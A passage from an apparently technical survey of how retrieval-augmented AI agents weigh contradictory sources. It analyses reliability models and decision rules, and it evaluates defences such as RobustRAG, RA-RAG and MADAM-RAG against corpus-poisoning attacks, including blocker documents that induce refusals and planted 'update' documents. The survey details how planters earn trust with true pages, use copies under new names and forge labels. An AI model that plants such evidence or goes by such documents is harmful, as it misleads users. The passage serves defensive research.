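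The basic model also treats a source that reports both X and Y as a randomiser, because such a source cannot be perfectly reliable, and ignores everything it has said on the subject. An honest site that corrects a misprint would lose all credibility. A wiki treated as a single source would lose it too if an outsider could add one page that contradicted the rest.

### Learning reliability from what a source says

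Weather forecasters can be scored against the weather, but most retrieved documents come from sources with no such record, so the agent has to judge a source by how well its claims fit what the agent already believes. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) calls this expectation-based updating, and calls judging a source by known results outcome-based updating.

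They simulated agents that used the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, in which reliability ranges from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Each agent received ten reports from one source on whether a hypothesis was true, and revised both its belief and its trust after each report. The simulations covered the whole range of true reliability, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. For comparison, another agent kept its trust fixed at about two thirds.

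An agent that revised its trust in the source was barely more accurate than one that kept its trust fixed. Both agents did badly when the source was wrong more often than right, even though Olsson's model allows for such a source. Bovens and Hartmann's model, applied one report at a time, gives nearly the same accuracy.

For example, suppose an agent using Olsson's model has no opinion about the bridge and an initial trust of two thirds, and one source asserts Y three times. The agent's belief in Y rises from 50 to 67, 80 and then 90 per cent. Its trust in the source also rises, from 67 to 75 per cent, because each new assertion fits a belief that the source itself created. The agent therefore can't tell a source that consistently lies from one that is consistently right.

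Part of the rise to 90 per cent is an error of method. Weighing all three assertions together, and allowing for their shared source of unknown quality, gives 80 per cent. The step-by-step agent overshoots because it treats its belief in the claim and its trust in the source as independent, even though the first report has made them dependent. Searching agents read documents a few at a time, so they can make the same mistake, and the order in which documents arrive can then change the answer.

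Independent knowledge helps somewhat. When the simulated agents knew in advance how often hypotheses of that sort were true, they estimated the source's reliability much better, at least when such hypotheses were nearly always true or nearly always false. Their beliefs improved less, and in those extreme cases they relied so heavily on what they already knew that they almost ignored the reports. An agent that does this is less likely to accept planted falsehoods, but it is also less likely to accept genuine corrections.

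### A source that earns trust before it lies

Someone planting evidence could publish accurate pages for months and then a false one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this kind of behaviour in economics. One person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by their actions. The other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information, and in some situations then benefits from using that reputation to deceive.

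The methods differ greatly in how many true statements the planter must publish before a lie prevails. The table gives these numbers for another worked example, in which a source publishes true statements that the agent can check, then reports Y for the bridge against three ordinary sources that give X.

| Method | True statements needed |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | No number is enough |
| Log weights, with r as the share of past statements that were right | 1 |
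| Log weights, with r estimated as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n true statements | 64 |
| Bovens and Hartmann's model, starting at a 60 per cent chance of reliability | 5 |
| Olsson's model, starting at a trust of two thirds | 63 |

If r is estimated as the raw share of correct statements, a source that has made one statement and got it right has r = 1 and an infinite weight, so these weights need a more cautious estimate of r. Trust rises quickly in Bovens and Hartmann's model because every source is either perfect or a randomiser, and a randomiser would seldom be right five times in a row. An attacker could easily make even 64 true statements by copying them from an encyclopaedia. This tactic doesn't work against majority voting, which ignores reputation, but an attacker could defeat majority voting with four new accounts.

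Exposure is also a weak deterrent. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a single proven falsehood permanently destroys a source's credibility, but the planter can start again under another name. The risk of losing a reputation deters people who have to keep the same identity, and Douceur's results explain why an open corpus cannot require anyone to do so.

A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because a source waiting to lie and a source that is simply honest publish the same true statements in the meantime. The record would appear either way. What the agent can do is allow for a probability d that the source has planted this particular answer whatever the truth. Its report of Y then multiplies the odds for Y by

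(d + (1 − d)r) / (d + (1 − d)(1 − r))

As r approaches 1, this approaches its upper limit of 1/d. If d is 5 per cent, even a flawless record is worth at most 20 to 1, too little to outweigh three ordinary sources at 64 to 1. If d is above about 1.6 per cent, X stays ahead however long the record is.

The value of d has to come from outside the record, for example from whether anyone stands to gain from the answer. Few people profit from a wrong date for a bridge, but clients pay sellers of generative engine optimisation for a place in a product ranking. The limit also applies to honest sources. If an archive with a perfect record discovered that the other three documents had copied a misprint, its correction would count for no more than 20 to 1. The agent would keep answering X unless it looked at the archive's evidence or traced the other three documents to their common origin.

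## Why cautious decision rules turn contradiction into refusal

An agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh a contradiction if it has a reliability, such as 0.8, for each source. For a page from an unknown site, it may have no basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.6 or 0.95. If it considers the whole range of values and guards against the worst one, a planted contradiction can make it refuse a question it would otherwise answer correctly, even if it does not believe the planted document.

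### Sets of probabilities and the maxmin rule

An imprecise credence represents a belief as a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and revise it by Bayes' rule. It quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who argues that evidence is sometimes too thin to support an exact number and that picking one anyway is false precision.

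Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on red is risky because it wins with a known probability of one third, while a bet on blue is ambiguous because its chance of winning could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than blue, but also on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

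Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that does fit them. The agent values an option f at its lowest expected payoff over a set C of probabilities, and picks the option with the highest such value:

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

Here u is the payoff from each outcome. In the worst case, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on blue never wins. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins two thirds of the time in its worst case, and a bet on "red or yellow" wins only a third. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if following this maxmin rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that mixing two equally good options never produces a worse one. The theorem does not specify which set of probabilities the agent should have, and a planted document causes harm by changing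 that set.

### The bridge question with an unknown source

The bridge figures are again worked examples with assumed payoffs and probabilities, not results from the works cited. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −2 and a refusal 0. If X has probability p, answering X is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is positive only if p is above 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Three reports, each with a known reliability of 0.8, give odds of 64 to 1 in favour of X. A fourth, planted document gives Y. If its reliability is r, the odds for X become 64(1 − r)/r.

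| Reliability of the planted report | Probability of X | Value of answering X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | −0.82 |

An agent that assumes r is 0.8 answers X. If it instead allows any r from 0.5 to 0.99, its worst case is −0.82 for X and −1.95 for Y, so it refuses under the maxmin rule.

The agent refuses because it bases its decision on the most damaging value of r. Uncertainty about r alone would not cause the refusal. An agent that spread its belief evenly over the same range would use the average, about 0.75, and give X a probability of 0.96.

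Refusal begins when the worst-case odds fall below 2 to 1:

64(1 − r)/r < 2, so r > 64/66 ≈ 0.97

This condition depends only on the upper end of the range. The planter therefore only has to widen the range enough that the agent can't rule out a reliability above 0.97, and doesn't have to make the document seem probably right. That threshold depends on the number of good sources and how heavily the decision rule penalizes an error.

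| Reports of X | Refusal begins above, if an error costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Three | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Four | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.96 |

Under this rule, a system that treats errors as very harmful is therefore easier to push into refusing to answer. If the upper end of the planted source's possible reliability is 1, no number of good sources is enough, because the agent allows for the possibility that the planted source is never wrong.

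A blocker document that gives no year can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that the records are sound. A warning whose reliability might be as high as 0.99 lowers the worst-case probability of X to 0.58, so the agent refuses. The threshold here also happens to be about 0.97.

### Limiting the trust given to unknown sources

The agent can remove the effect by capping the reliability of any source it knows nothing about. With a cap of 0.9, the worst-case odds for X are about 7 to 1 and the agent answers. The cap need not be arbitrary, because even a small chance of planting limits how far a source can move the odds. If that chance is at least about 3.1 per cent under every probability in the set, the odds for X stay at 2 to 1 or better.

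Capping each document is not enough if the planter can post several. Two reports of Y, each capped at 0.9 and treated as independent, divide the odds for X by 81, and the agent refuses again. The limit has to apply to the combined weight of all unknown sources that might share an author. This limit also weakens honest corrections.

The agent also needs a lower limit on the reliability of the good sources. *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing* (Epstein and Schneider, 2008) analyses investors who are averse to ambiguity and receive news of uncertain quality. They act as if they assume the worst about its quality, so they react more strongly to bad news than to good. The maxmin agent treats the bridge documents the same way, because its worst case for X combines unreliable reports of X with a reliable report of Y. If the three good sources could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 reliable,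 the agent refuses once the planted report's reliability might exceed 0.86. If they could be as low as 0.55, it refuses even when nobody has planted anything.

### When any message widens the set

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied dilation, in which new evidence widens a set of credences whatever the evidence turns out to be. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, ran an experiment on a clear case. People bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of two colours, then received a message naming one of the colours. Whether the message was true depended on a draw from a bag of unknown composition.

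Suppose the probability of red is exactly 50 per cent before such a message arrives, and the message could be right anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the time. After a message of either "red" or "blue", the probability of red lies between 20 and 80 per cent. A maxmin agent with no other aversion to risk would have valued a bet that pays $20 if red comes up at $10 before the message but values it at $4 afterwards, so it would pay to avoid hearing the message.

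With precise probabilities, free information is normally worth having before a final decision, a familiar result that Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. By contrast, a searching agent that follows maxmin could have a reason to leave a page unopened.

Dilation requires the agent to be unsure how the message relates to the truth. If the agent knows the source's exact reliability, or is certain that the document would have appeared whichever year was right, a precise credence stays precise. The agent must also allow that the message might mislead more often than not. In the bridge case, a fourth source with a reliability between 0.2 and 0.8 would widen the probability of X from 0.985 to a range of 0.94 to 0.996, whether it reported X or Y. With a reliability between 0.5 and 0.99, only the contradictory report, Y, would do harm,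 because it would extend the range downwards, while a report of X would extend it only upwards.

Dilation alone is not enough to cause a refusal. In the example with reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, either report lowers the guaranteed value of answering from 0.95 to 0.82. The agent still answers because the lowest probability that its answer is correct is 0.94, well above the threshold of 2/3.

People also don't seem to react to dilation as the theory predicts. Shishkin and Ortoleva found that participants who were averse or neutral to ambiguity typically did not change the value they put on the bet after a message, and put no value, positive or negative, on receiving it. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may update by some other rule or choose not to process this kind of information. An agent that ignored the fourth bridge document in the same way would keep its odds of 64 to 1 and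 answer X.

### Other rules, and one more search

Maxmin is only one of several ways to choose with a set of probabilities. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five. Applied to the bridge question, with X between 0.39 and 0.98 likely, they give these results:

| Rule | Which options it allows | Bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | The best worst case | Refuse |
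| Maximax | The best best case | Answer X |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under some probability in the set | Answer X or refuse |
| Maximality | Any option that no other beats under every probability in the set | Answer X or refuse |
| Interval dominance | Any option whose best case is at least as good as every other option's worst case | Answer X or refuse |

Only maxmin requires refusal. The three rules that allow both replies leave the agent to choose between them in some other way, for example by a standing preference for answering. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a similar difference between maxmin and a unanimity rule, which prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. On the bridge question, unanimity does not rank answering X against refusing, while maxmin compares their worst cases and chooses refusal.

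Troffaes's example shows a weakness in that caution. The probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, and one of six options yields 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Maxmin selects that option, although for every probability in the range some other option has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. Refusing to answer the bridge question is easier to defend, because it is the best reply if the probability of X is between 0.39 and 0.67.

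The choice need not be between answering and refusing at once. Suppose the agent can consult one more independent source with a known reliability of 0.8, then answer if that source gives X and refuse if it gives Y. If X has probability p, this plan is worth

0.8p − 2 × 0.2(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.4

In the worst case, with p at 0.39, that comes to 0.07. The maxmin agent should therefore search again before refusing if the search costs less than 0.07. If the new source reports X, the worst-case probability rises to 0.72 and the agent answers. A report of X lifts the worst case above 2/3 only if the source's reliability is at least 0.76, so the agent needs a source it already knows something about rather than another unknown page.

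The agent also has to judge its plan as a whole rather than one step at a time. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. An agent that applies maxmin to each bet separately declines both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Similarly, an agent that weighed only the immediate payoff of a search would stop and refuse, because a search has no payoff by itself.

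A reply that gives both years with their sources may be even better. If it were worth 0.2 to the user whichever year was right, maxmin would choose it over both refusal and the extra search. The planted document would then cause a hedge instead of a refusal, but the hedge would still leave the user worse off than a plain answer would.

### Whether people or models follow maxmin

Experiments on people give maxmin only weak support. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 studies in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59 per cent. But *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that people made Ellsberg's choice just as often in an experiment where maxmin and the other classical models could not explain it.

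People may instead be wary of anyone who knows more than they do. In most such experiments somebody else knows what is in the urn, and when *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* removed that advantage, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. Such wariness is a sensible response to planted documents, because whoever wrote them often knows more than the agent. But it justifies discounting the suspect document, whereas maxmin makes the agent allow for the document being almost infallible.

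Language models can show the same preference in a simple gamble. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before answering. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose almost entirely by expected value when the probabilities were known. This combination is consistent with maxmin, but also with any rule that applies a small penalty for ambiguity. The models may also just have learned the usual response to a famous puzzle. The test included no conflicting documents and no option to refuse.

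The attack experiments fit the calculation poorly, and none of them shows that a language model follows maxmin. A maxmin agent with the payoffs above never answers Y if any probability in its set makes X more than one third likely, yet the tested models often adopted planted answers. In the bridge calculation, a fourth good report restores the answer, but adding good documents did not stop GPT-5.2 from refusing under TabooRAG, which relied on invented danger. Other refusals may have come from instructions to say "I don't know" when information is missing.

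A better test would plant a document that contradicts the others but contains no warning or command. It would vary the number of good sources, the penalty for an error and the stated limit on the unknown source's reliability. A model that followed maxmin would switch between answering and refusing near the calculated thresholds. If a model instead refused because of safety training, changing the stated limit should make little difference.

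## Trials of methods that vote on, weigh or filter sources

The reliability of an agent's sources is seldom known, so the agent cannot simply apply the formulas for weighing them. Researchers have built systems that try to work without this information. Some limit how much any one document can contribute to the answer, some estimate reliability from how often sources agree, and others compare the documents with what the model learned in training.

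### One answer from each group of documents

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so a planted one can change how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which is designed to prevent this. RobustRAG splits the retrieved documents into groups, by default one document each, and has the model answer the question from each group alone. A planted document can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

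The system still has to combine the answers, and a simple vote would treat "X" and "the bridge opened in X" as different replies. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. Each answer can add at most one to a word's count, and the system drops words whose count is below a threshold

μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short factual questions the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the documents again.

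If ten documents each yield an answer, the threshold is 2, and a word that comes only from the planted document is dropped. With five answers or fewer, the threshold is at most 1, so the planted word survives. In the bridge case there are four answers and the threshold is 0.8. Both X and Y reach the final step, in alphabetical order and without their counts, so the model has no record that three documents supported X. The stricter setting used for biographies (α = 0.4) would raise the threshold to 1.6 and remove Y.

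A second version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions as it writes. For each next word, the system adds the probabilities the model assigns when it reads each group of documents separately. One group can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the totals for the top two words are too close, the system can use the word the model would choose without any documents. This version suits longer replies, which lose too much when reduced to keywords.

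### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks says little about an attack that nobody has tried. RobustRAG comes with a certificate instead, which is a proof about a particular question. Let k be the number of retrieved documents and k′ the number that are planted. The certificate guarantees that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every reply r′ that the attacker can bring about

M scores a reply against the correct answer a. For short questions, M is 1 if a appears in the reply and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know the whole system and the question, write anything in the k′ documents, and place them anywhere in the list.

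The proof works because the attacker's text, whatever it says, can change the count only by a limited amount. Take a multiple-choice question with ten retrieved documents, one of them planted. The other nine are genuine, since the planted one pushes out only the lowest-ranked document. If the leading answer among the nine is at least two votes ahead, one more vote for a rival cannot change or tie the result. When the method uses keywords, some words are kept whatever the attacker does, some can never be kept, and the attacker controls whether the rest are kept. The certifying program tries every combination of the words in this last group and checks each resulting reply. If the group has more than about 15 words, the program certifies nothing.

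With one planted document among ten, two small models had a certified accuracy of 69 to 71 per cent on multiple-choice questions. On questions that required a written answer it was 26 to 38 per cent, although the same systems answered 53 to 71 per cent correctly without an attack. Real attacks did much less damage than the certified worst case. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 80 per cent of RealtimeQA questions against an undefended Mistral-7B, and on 15 per cent against the keyword version of the defence.

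The guarantee holds only when useful genuine documents outnumber planted ones. When five of the ten documents were planted, certified accuracy fell to zero. The condition is hard to meet even with one planted document, because for many questions only one or two of the retrieved passages contain the answer. A certified reply may also be less helpful than it sounds, because "Either X or Y" scores 1 as long as one of them is correct.

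### Whether RobustRAG resists blocker documents

One blocker cannot jam a question that has a RobustRAG certificate against one planted document. RobustRAG leaves "I don't know" replies out of its count, because most retrieved documents may not address the question and such replies would otherwise often win. A blocker that makes its own group reply "I don't know" therefore only takes up one place in the list. The certificate covers this case because the certifying program considers planted documents that produce no answer as well as those that produce one.

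Larger groups weaken this protection because a blocker in a group of three can suppress two good documents along with itself. In tests with the second version of RobustRAG, Mistral-7B lost seven points of ordinary accuracy. Using groups of three removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy.

The keyword version also recognises abstentions only by the phrase "I don't know". TabooRAG's blockers often produced that reply when the system's instructions supplied the wording. But a refusal that cites legal protection would count as an answer, and its keywords, such as "confidential", would be counted too. With six or more answers, these words would fall below the threshold, but with fewer they could reach the final step and perhaps cause a second refusal. This is a deduction from the algorithm, since the main experiments used prompt injection and PoisonedRAG and no blocker documents.

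### Votes weighted by estimated reliability

RobustRAG gives equal weight to each group of documents, whoever published them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced RA-RAG, which gives each source one weighted vote. A source can be a news site, a social media account or a single politician. The system searches each source separately and answers the question from that source's documents. If the documents don't support an answer, a checking model replaces it with "I don't know". Another model groups answers that mean the same thing.

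Nobody tells the system which sources are reliable. It estimates this beforehand from a set of questions that several sources answer:

1. Give all N sources the same weight.
2. Take a weighted vote on every question.
3. Set each source's estimated reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the vote, leaving out abstentions.
4. Give the source the weight v = Nw − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

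With nine sources, a source that matches the vote 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches it 10 per cent of the time gets −0.1. The rule is cruder than the optimal log weights but has the same purpose.

In the hardest test each of nine sources was either honest, and right 90 per cent of the time, or adversarial, and right 10 per cent of the time. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the result. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B:

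| Method | One adversarial source | Four | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.560 | 0.345 | 0.168 |
| RobustRAG | 0.678 | 0.444 | 0.192 |
| Plain majority of sources | 0.744 | 0.632 | 0.312 |
| RA-RAG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.552 |
| Vote weighted by true reliability | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.555 |

Weighting sources does no better than a plain majority vote when one source is adversarial. With seven adversarial sources, it scores 24 points higher than the majority vote and falls within a fraction of a point of the score achievable with perfect knowledge of the sources. Ordinary RAG, in that seven-source case, scores below the 0.238 that the same model gets with no documents. Part of RA-RAG's lead over the first two rows comes from searching each source separately, which the majority vote also does.

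The agreement-based method could find two reliable sources among seven unreliable ones because the unreliable sources were not coordinated. Each drew its false answer at random from nine possibilities, so two that gave false answers to the same question agreed only about one time in nine, while the reliable sources agreed nearly always. If one planter had controlled all seven and given the same false answers everywhere, those sources would have matched the vote and received the high weights. The 0.552 result is therefore evidence about unrelated bad sources and does not apply to a network run by one author.

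Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and one news account on X by checking their claims against Google News.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that fact-checks found true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| News account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but they are for claims that many outlets cover. The researchers say that the method would work less well on specialised subjects, where there is little to compare against. They add that the weights are fixed between updates, so a hijacked account keeps its weight until the next one. A respected wiki would also keep its weight after an outsider added a false page.

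### Comparison with the model's own knowledge

In AstuteRAG, the model first writes its own document about the question from what it learned in training, according to Wang and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline. It then sorts this document and the retrieved ones into groups whose contents agree, and answers from the group it rates most reliable. In the bridge case, a model that learned X in training would have four documents for X and one for Y.

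Sorting documents into groups and picking the best group works when there is one right answer and the model has learned it. On an ambiguous question, two correct documents can end up in different groups. For example, a system that picks the best group will leave out either the basketball player or the professor when asked for Michael Jordan's birth year.

Wang and colleagues proposed MADAM-RAG to avoid this. Each document gets its own agent (a separate copy of the same model), which answers from that document alone. An aggregator, again the same model, summarises the answers and explains which it accepts. The agents see the summary and may defend or revise their answers. This repeats until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds. The aggregator can accept several answers if they concern different people.

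The first round isolates documents as RobustRAG does. In later rounds, the summary can carry a planted document's arguments to every other agent, so no certificate is possible.

The RAMDocs dataset tests whether a system can keep several true answers and still reject false ones. It has 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each valid answer. Each question also has up to two documents in which a false name or value replaces the right one, and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. The average is 5.5 documents per question. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the false ones.

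The table also includes FaithEval, whose questions have one right answer and come with some false evidence, and AmbigDocs, whose questions are ambiguous but come with no false documents. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, all documents together | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AstuteRAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
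| Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents together | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AstuteRAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, seeking a single answer hurt when several were right. AstuteRAG raised the model's score by 13 points where one answer was right but lowered it by more than 36 points where several were. On RAMDocs, the best existing method was the ordinary one of giving Llama all the documents at once, which scored 32.60. MADAM-RAG scored 34.40, which still leaves about two thirds of the questions wrong.

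Every method did worse as the number of false documents grew. In a separate test on 200 questions, one document supported each of two valid answers, and the researchers added up to three documents supporting a false one. The scores of AstuteRAG and the ordinary method both fell by 46 per cent. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher than theirs. MADAM-RAG also did better when one valid answer had more documents than the other, while the other methods tended to omit the answer with fewer documents.

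### A planted document that avoids contradiction

These methods look for disagreement between sources, so an attacker might do better to avoid it. *PURPOSE*, published in August 2026, tests that idea. Its planted document is consistent with what is already known but reports a recent event that changes the answer. If the question is who runs Apple, for example, the document says that Tim Cook has stepped down and names a successor.

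The researchers tested the attack on AstuteRAG, MADAM-RAG and FaithfulRAG, which uses the model's knowledge to check retrieved text fact by fact. They ran each method with three datasets and five models, for a total of 45 settings. Each setting had 100 questions, with one planted document per question and five documents retrieved. The new attack had the highest success rate in 35 settings. Its success rate was on average 9.7 points higher than that of the strongest of three earlier attacks, and 14.7 points higher against AstuteRAG.

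To score the replies, a language model sorted each one into one of four classes:

| Class | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Correct | Supports only the true answer |
| Incorrect | Supports only the planted answer |
| Both | Treats both answers as plausible |
| Neither | Refuses, or does not address the question |

The strict attack success rate counts only replies that give the planted answer alone, while the main rate also counts replies that give both the planted and the true answer. Accuracy counts replies that give the true answer, alone or with the planted one. A reply that gives both therefore counts towards both accuracy and the main success rate, so the two figures can add up to more than 100 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with MADAM-RAG on Natural Questions, accuracy was 55 per cent, strict success 39 per cent and main success 64 per cent. These figures imply that 25 per cent of replies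 gave both answers, 30 per cent gave only the true one and 6 per cent gave neither. The classification matched human labels on 293 of 300 replies.

The next table gives the main success rate on Natural Questions, followed in brackets by the same system's accuracy without planted evidence.

| Model | Ordinary RAG | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% (73%) | 61% (89%) | 80% (60%) | 64% (62%) |
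| GPT-5.2 | 69% (77%) | 11% (89%) | 76% (66%) | 21% (36%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% (67%) | 32% (89%) | 78% (70%) | 28% (48%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% (74%) | 71% (90%) | 81% (76%) | 57% (74%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% (60%) | 19% (89%) | 79% (75%) | 26% (59%) |

FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection. AstuteRAG barely helped Llama-3.3-70B, but with GPT-5.2 it held the attack's success rate to 11 per cent on Natural Questions and 8 per cent on MS MARCO, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 89 to 84 per cent.

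Even GPT-5.2 paired with AstuteRAG was vulnerable on HotpotQA, where the new attack succeeded on 23 per cent of questions and an earlier one called PARADOX, which presents the true answer as outdated, succeeded on 41 per cent. The researchers tested a third attack, CorruptRAG, separately and did not include it in the count of 45 settings. Against this pairing it beat the new attack on all three datasets, succeeding on 18 per cent of questions in Natural Questions, 49 per cent in HotpotQA and 15 per cent in MS MARCO. An operator who read only the headline result would therefore underestimate the risk. HotpotQA questions join facts about less famous people and things, and GPT-5.2 may remember fewer of the answers.

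With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate against MADAM-RAG was 21 per cent, but a low rate can mean that the system has stopped answering. After the planting, 56 of 100 replies gave neither the correct answer nor the planted one. Even with a clean corpus, the system answered only 36 per cent of the questions correctly. On the other two datasets, its clean accuracy was 34 and 41 per cent, compared with 85 and 88 per cent for ordinary RAG.

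The attack also worked on facts that do not change. Averaged over the five models, it succeeded against AstuteRAG on 34 per cent of the Natural Questions items about changeable facts, 39 per cent of those about past facts that new evidence could revise, and 40 per cent of those about facts fixed by definition. The last two rates are high enough to matter, but the first group had only 18 questions, so the order of the three means little.

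It is less clear than the paper suggests that the attack succeeds because its documents avoid contradiction. A judge did rate their conflict with known facts at only 1.1 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 for documents from the earlier attacks. But the researchers also built the document up in steps and tested each version on Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Version of the planted document | Success, AstuteRAG | Success, MADAM-RAG |
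|---|---|---|
| Only the false answer | 19% | 49% |
| With an invented event | 34% | 52% |
| With the event fitted to known facts | 34% | 64% |
| Also matched to the question, with unnamed authorities | 54% | 56% |
| With named authorities | 61% | 64% |

Making the event consistent with known facts added 12 points against MADAM-RAG but nothing against AstuteRAG, the method that relies most on the model's internal knowledge. The largest gain against AstuteRAG came from matching the text to the question and mentioning authorities. Both a smooth explanation of the change and the way the text is presented seem to matter.

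The researchers conclude that a defence should check whether a claimed update is traceable and correctly dated. None of the three methods they tested does this. An agent that could search might look for the announcement itself, but the earlier experiments with searching agents suggest that it would need to be told to do so.

### Filters based on source type, rank or similarity

A system can also act before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity score by a fixed weight for its type of source:

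score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(source type of d)

Peer-reviewed studies had a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A planted AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27 (0.9 × 0.30) and rank below a government page with a similarity of only 0.31.

The researchers tested this weighting with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of them planted. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, even though every one was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-written. On two queries the planted share doubled. The researchers think the new weights had pushed out harmless low-ranked pages, which made room for planted ones. With only ten queries and no generated answers, the trial shows little more than that the method is easy to build.

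Pages with forged labels were harder to suppress, because relabelling a planted page as peer-reviewed more than triples its score. The method therefore needs labels that a document's author can't write.

ReliabilityRAG, a design from 2025, uses the search engine's ranking to judge how reliable documents are. It looks for the largest set of retrieved documents that do not contradict each other, favouring highly ranked documents when there is a choice. In the bridge example, it would keep the three documents that give X. Rankings have an advantage over labels because search companies have spent decades making them hard to manipulate, though sellers of generative engine optimisation claim they can do so.

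TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by similarity, to catch batches of planted text with nearly the same wording, and then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. A single planted document has no near-duplicates, so only the second stage can stop it, which may be why TrustRAG's results are mixed. It worked well against the plainly stated false answers in Dahal and Xiong's test, but DenialRAG's documents, which argue against the true answer, often got past it, at least as measured by substring matching.

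### Forged labels, copies and minority truths

None of these papers tests all the methods against the same attacks, but the methods' designs imply how each would handle three variations on the bridge question. In the first, the planted page claims to come from the council. In the second, five copies of Y appear under different names, against three documents for X. In the third, nobody plants anything, but nine documents repeat a misprint and only an archive has the right year.

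| Method | Forged council page | Five copies of Y | Archive against nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (keywords) | Little effect on the count | X and Y both reach the final step | Drops the archive's year |
| RA-RAG | No effect if the system records where pages come from | Y wins if the names have earned normal weights | Drops it unless the nine have very low weights |
| AstuteRAG | May make Y's group look more reliable | Depends on whether the model remembers X | Keeps it if the model already knows it |
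| MADAM-RAG | Gives Y's agent an argument | Five agents argue for Y | Gives it an agent of its own |
| Source-aware reranking | Raises Y's score | Scores each copy separately | Ranks it high if archives have a high weight |
| ReliabilityRAG | No effect without a high search rank | Y forms the larger consistent set | Drops it |
| TrustRAG | Little effect on the first stage | Catches copies with similar wording | Keeps it if the model already knows it |

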